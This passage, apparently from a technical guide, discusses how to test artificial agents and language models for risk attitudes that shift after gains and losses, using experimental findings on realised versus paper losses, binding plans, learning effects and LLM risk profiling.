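Experiments on people suggest that tests should vary whether a gamble can win back an earlier loss, as well as the order of outcomes. In Thaler and Johnson's experiment, described earlier, people took more risk after a gain and less after a loss. But *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) notes that Thaler and Johnson also found more risk-taking after a loss when the gamble offered a chance to break even. A trading program that has just lost 10 should therefore face both its usual flip, which could win back the loss, and the half-size flip of +6 or −5, which could not.

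Whether a loss has been settled may also matter. A loss is realised when money changes hands, and until then it is a paper loss. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, found that people avoided risk after a realised loss but took more risk after a paper loss, and proposed that this explains why some studies find more risk-taking after losses and others find less.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated his main experiment with 203 people. Participants could bet up to €2 on each of four throws of a die. One lucky number paid seven times the stake, and any other number lost it. After the third throw, the experimenters settled up with some participants but not others, then compared the two groups' bets on the fourth throw.

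After losses, people bet 16 cents less on average if the experimenters had settled up. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents found in the original experiment. Bets fell after realised losses, but Merkle and colleagues could not confirm that they rose after paper losses. After gains, people bet 22 cents less if the experimenters had paid them, and this difference was significant. Settling up made no significant difference in two further experiments with 304 people, where the gambles were symmetric or had a small chance of a large loss.

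For an artificial agent, the tester can credit each reward as soon as it is earned in one condition and only at the end in another. A program whose θ changes as rewards are credited will behave differently in the two conditions, even if it sees every result immediately. A tester who always credits rewards at the end would miss this change in θ.

These findings give mixed support to Dillenberger and Rozen's prediction that people are more cautious after a disappointment than after an elation. In their model all the reward comes at the end, so its disappointments are closest to paper losses, after which Imas found more risk-taking. However, Imas compared two kinds of loss, while the prediction compares losses with gains. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, did find the predicted pattern, with more risk-taking after a gain and less after a loss. With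 negatively skewed gambles, where the rare outcome is a large loss, realising the outcomes made little difference. A designer who wants an agent to react to losses as people do would first have to specify which people and which gambles the agent should match.

### A plan against the later act

A tester can ask for an agent's plan as a prediction ("What will you do after a loss?") or as a preference ("What should happen after a loss, if your instruction will be carried out automatically?"), and the answers can differ. An agent that correctly predicts its own change of mind will pass a test based on the first question, even if it would much rather keep its original plan.

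The table shows the answers to both questions for the earlier two-coin game without an entry fee. Except in the first row, losing the first flip raises the program's θ from 0.005 to 0.02. The last column shows the most each program would pay at the start for a contract that forces it to accept the second flip after a loss.

| Program | Its binding instruction after a loss | Its prediction | What it does | Price of the contract |
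|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed θ of 0.005 | Accept | Accept | Accepts | 0 |
| Naive | Accept | Accept | Refuses | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Accept | Refuse | Refuses | 0.367 |
| Recursive | Refuse | Refuse | Refuses | 0 |

The naive and sophisticated programs fail because their actions differ from the instructions they would have given. The recursive program passes, although it refuses the same flip. To find out what an agent would do without the contract, the tester needs a second copy of the agent that gives no binding instruction.

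Heimer and colleagues ran experiments with this kind of design on 2,621 people, 295 of them in the main experiment. Participants could invest 50 cents in a gamble with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it. One group could take a single gamble, and another could take a long series of them and leave at any time. A third group could take the same series but first had to state the gain and the loss at which they would stop. These limits were binding, so participants had good reason to state what they really wanted.

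More than 80% of the plans were to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and only 7% were the reverse. On average, the limit on gains was more than three times the limit on losses. But people who could decide as they went along were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

The difference matters even though every gamble is fair. Suppose someone bets 1 at a time and plans to stop when they are 1 down or 3 up. Given enough rounds, they have a 75% chance of losing 1 and a 25% chance of winning 3. If they instead plan to stop when they are 1 up or 3 down, they have a 75% chance of winning 1 and a 25% chance of losing 3. Both plans have a mean of zero, but the first has a small chance of a big win and the second has a small chance of a big loss.

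Heimer and colleagues explain the pattern with cumulative prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point. At the start, the small chance of a big win makes the series attractive. Once people have lost, stopping means accepting the loss, so they carry on.

A similar reversal appeared in the records of 187,521 traders at an online brokerage between 2013 and 2015. The brokerage required traders to set a gain limit and a loss limit when they opened a position, but let them change the limits or close the position early. 46% of traders most often planned to exit sooner after a loss than after a gain, 32% most often planned the opposite, and 22% most often kept the brokerage's default of equal limits.

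Traders most often moved the loss limit further away when a position was losing, and most often closed a winning position by hand before it reached the gain limit. Taking borrowed money into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points larger than its gain limit. Simulated returns from the original plans had a skewness of +0.3, but the traders' actual returns had a skewness of −3.29, which here means that the few very large results were mostly losses.

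The field data are weaker evidence of inconsistency than the experiments. Traders knew they could change their limits, so their original limits may not have been serious plans. They may also have changed their view of the market, although half of the positions lasted less than 3.6 hours, which left little time for news. In the laboratory, participants knew the odds and could learn nothing about the next gamble from winning or losing.

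People in these experiments took more risk after paper losses than after paper gains, the opposite of Dillenberger and Rozen's prediction. It is also the opposite of the trading program's mistake, which was to stop after a loss when it had planned to continue. A test that checks only for excessive caution would miss an agent that takes too much risk after losses.

An artificial agent can also fail this test because it has lost track of its plan. To check for this, the tester should show the agent its earlier plan just before it acts and compare the result with a run that has no reminder. If the agent follows the plan only when reminded, the fault is probably in its memory. However, a language model can mistake the reminder for an instruction to comply, so the tester should word it neutrally and say that the agent may choose either option.

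### An offer of commitment

Paying for a commitment is evidence that an agent expects to act against its present preferences only if the agent could take the same option without the commitment. If the program must sign a contract in advance to take the second flip after a loss, even a program with a fixed θ will pay up to 0.367, because the flip is worth that much to it. The program with a fixed θ has no reason to pay if it can take the flip without the contract.

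An agent that pays nothing isn't necessarily consistent, because the naive program won't pay either. The tester therefore also has to check whether the agent's acts match its plans. An agent that pays nothing is probably consistent if it keeps its plans, but if it breaks them, it doesn't foresee its own behaviour.

In an experiment by Heimer and colleagues, more participants started gambling when they could bind themselves to a plan than when they could not, which suggests that some expected to deviate. But in another version, participants stated limits that they could later ignore. They were just as willing to start as those with binding limits, and most then broke their plans. Heimer and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how well a non-binding plan will restrain them.

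Another possible explanation is that having a plan made the series look more attractive, whether or not the plan was binding. Both groups had to write one down before deciding whether to start. The same could happen with an artificial agent, since asking a language model for a plan gives it more text to reason from. A cleaner test would ask every copy of the agent for a plan and then let only some of them make it binding.

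The commitment test also can't show which preference is right. In a separate study that presented the same decisions differently, Heimer and colleagues found support for judging people's welfare by their plans instead of their later choices. For an artificial agent, it is up to the principal to decide which of the two to go by.

### The same tests after more learning

Before further training, the tester should write down the rankings that training must not reverse. For the trading program, the list might include a sure 1 over a sure 0.5, a flip of +13 or −10 over the usual flip, and the usual flip over a sure 0. The first two should hold whatever the agent learns, as long as it still knows the stated payoffs and odds. The third depends on θ and on the agent's beliefs about the coin, so the tester has to measure those beliefs again before calling a reversal a failure.

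A before-and-after comparison can mislead, because answering the same questions repeatedly can change the answers. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people in the UK and Germany the same 15 choices between lotteries five times, without telling them any results. By the last round, the choices of 40% of participants fitted expected utility theory exactly, nearly twice as many as in the first round. If these people had received training between the first and last rounds, the training would have seemed to make them more rational.

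To separate the effects of training from those of practice, a control copy can take both tests but skip the training. If it changes by the same amount as the trained copy, the training wasn't responsible. A frozen program with no memory shouldn't improve with practice, but an agent that keeps notes might, as might a language model that takes both tests in one conversation.

Some of the apparent changes may also be harmless. Nearly half of the participants who were consistent throughout were indifferent between at least two lotteries, so they could choose either one without contradicting themselves. A tester can check for indifference by slightly increasing one option's payoff. If the agent then always chooses that option, the earlier changes probably came from indifference.

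Dohmen and Gerasimou also propose a check that works without fitting a utility function. It uses pairs of lotteries in which one is safer, meaning that every risk-averse person with an increasing utility function would choose it or be indifferent between the two. An agent that prefers the safer lottery in one pair should also prefer it in any other pair that covers an overlapping range of payoffs. If an agent chooses the safer lottery in one such pair but strictly prefers the riskier one in another, it cannot be maximising a single expected utility of those payoffs.

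However, the check only detects a switch between avoiding and seeking risk. The trading program is risk-averse at both θ = 0.005 and θ = 0.02, so it would pass every time. A tester who cares about the degree of caution still has to measure certainty equivalents.

### Risk attitudes in language models

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested six small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They gave each model a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance, with prompts in a cautious, neutral or bold tone. They also gave the models pairs of lotteries and looked for the utility function that best predicted the models' choices. In the table, higher scores mean more tolerance for risk, and the last column is the share of new choices that the best utility function predicted.

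| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 60.1% |

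The "Instruct" models are the base models with further training to follow instructions. This training hardly changed the scores under a neutral prompt, where all six models were rated average. But it made the models more sensitive to the prompt's tone. The gap between the cautious and bold prompts rose from about 10 points to 27 for Llama, and from 20 to 29 for Qwen.

Prompt wording is therefore a serious confound in any test of reward history. "You lost 10" and "Unfortunately, you have lost yet another 10" report the same loss, but the second may also suggest caution. The tester should use several neutral wordings and keep them the same for gains and losses.

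The last column shows why fitting a risk coefficient to every model can be misleading. A utility function that predicts only 60% of a model's choices between two options explains very little about how the model decides. Wang and colleagues make this point about earlier studies, which often interpreted the fitted function without checking how well it fit. They also report that reasoning models gave volatile answers to a second questionnaire and sometimes did not reach a final answer.

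They then tried to give the models a specified attitude to risk. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not improve the match with the target. Fine-tuning worked better. After supervised training on the target's choices, the models matched between 58% and 97% of new choices, depending on the model and the target, compared with between 85% and 98% after DPO. DPO did better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target.

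Some of these targets may have been easy to imitate. The most risk-seeking one valued a prize x in proportion to x⁶, so a model could usually match its choices by always picking the option with the largest prize. DPO matched this target best for five of the six models.

The trained attitude carried over only partly to other questions. With four options instead of two, the DPO models matched between 71% and 94% of the target's choices, compared with 25% for random guessing. A questionnaire showed that training on lotteries mainly changed attitudes to financial risk, with smaller changes for ethical, health and social risks.

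The model trained toward the most risk-seeking target also rated risky situations as less dangerous than the other models did. Training meant to change its taste for risk seems to have also changed its beliefs about danger, or at least what it says about them. A tester who measures only choices after such training can't tell how much of the increase in risk-taking comes from the change in taste and how much from the change in beliefs.

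In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models show the risk attitudes people would expect of a given persona. The models made reasonable decisions in simple situations but did worse in more complex economic tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) improved how they handled losses.

These experiments measured choices at one moment, so they don't show whether a model's attitude to risk changes after wins and losses. The coding offers described earlier are a closer test, and most models became less risk-averse after losing more than $2. But those losses also gave the models evidence about their own ability, so the change may reflect new beliefs about that ability, a new attitude to risk, or both.

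Suppose a model accepts a gamble at the start of a conversation and refuses it after two losses. The text of the conversation has changed, but the model's parameters and the rule that turns that text into a choice have not. The text plays the same part as the "confidence" in Haskell's example. The shift can still be a change of taste in the narrow sense used here, if the model values the gamble less while its beliefs and stock stay the same. The change disappears when the conversation ends, unless the model saves it in notes or its developers train on the transcript.

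Three further versions of the conversation help to separate the causes:

- The model reads about the same two losses, but another player suffered them. If it still refuses, it is probably reacting to the information or the mood of the text, not to its own losses.
- The model starts a new conversation that states only its current balance. If it still refuses, the balance is enough to explain the change.
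- The model sees the same losses after a clear statement that each gamble uses a fresh, fair coin. If it now accepts, it had probably been treating the losses as evidence about the odds.

If the model refuses only after its own losses, even when it knows the odds and has the same balance, the most likely explanation is that its preferences have changed. The tester should then ask the model for a binding instruction at the start of a new conversation, to find out whether it would have chosen to refuse.

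### What choices cannot reveal

Even perfect records of an agent's behaviour may not determine its attitude to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) study an observer who knows the rewards and the odds and must infer an agent's utility function from its optimal behaviour. The agent maximises the expected value of this function, which increases with its total reward.

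Many utility functions can provably fit the same behaviour in one environment. Two functions that fit equally well can lead to entirely different policies once the odds or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is nearly optimal for one of them can be clearly bad for the other.

For example, if the trading program accepts the flip of +12 or −10, the observer learns only that its θ is below about 0.0166. It could be 0.005 or 0.015. If the possible loss rises from 10 to 11, the flip is worth 0.17 to a program with θ = 0.005 and −0.49 to one with θ = 0.015, so the first would accept it and the second would refuse.

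Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible θ values. An agent that accepts the first flip and refuses the second must have a θ between about 0.0076 and 0.0166. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the observer can identify the utility function exactly after seeing every optimal policy for every possible set of odds and rewards, though no real test comes close to covering them all. The environments also have to involve chance, because when the result of every action is certain, the agent takes the largest total reward whatever its utility function.

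Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step problem, depending on how much they had already earned. Ten of them gave answers that depended on their past rewards. This supports modelling people as agents that keep track of their total reward, but it isn't evidence of changing tastes, because a fixed utility function such as the logarithm can produce the same behaviour.

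A designer has an easier task than this observer because the designer already knows which utility function the agent should have. One of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms tests a proposed function by estimating how much expected utility, measured by that function, the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If the intended θ is 0.005 and the program refuses its usual flip, the loss is equivalent to a sure 0.70, and the program fails. But a program with a θ of 0.015 would accept the flip and pass, so a pass only means that the test found no difference.

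The problem gets harder if θ may depend on reward history. A tester can't infer θ after losses from choices made after wins without assuming some rule that connects the two, and no tester can try every possible history. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2025) show in *Learning about Stability of Risk Preferences* that, under minimal assumptions, people's choices can partially identify how stable their risk preferences are.

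If the beliefs and the entropic formula have already passed their own checks, a tester can still show that θ has moved without finding its exact value. If the program accepts the usual flip after wins and refuses it after losses, its θ was below 0.0166 after the wins and above 0.0166 after the losses. With this flip, the tester would miss a change from 0.005 to 0.010, because the program would accept the flip both times. A flip of +12 or −11 would reveal that change, because the program accepts it only if θ is below about 0.0076. The tester should offer borderline gambles like this one after every type of history the agent is likely to meet.
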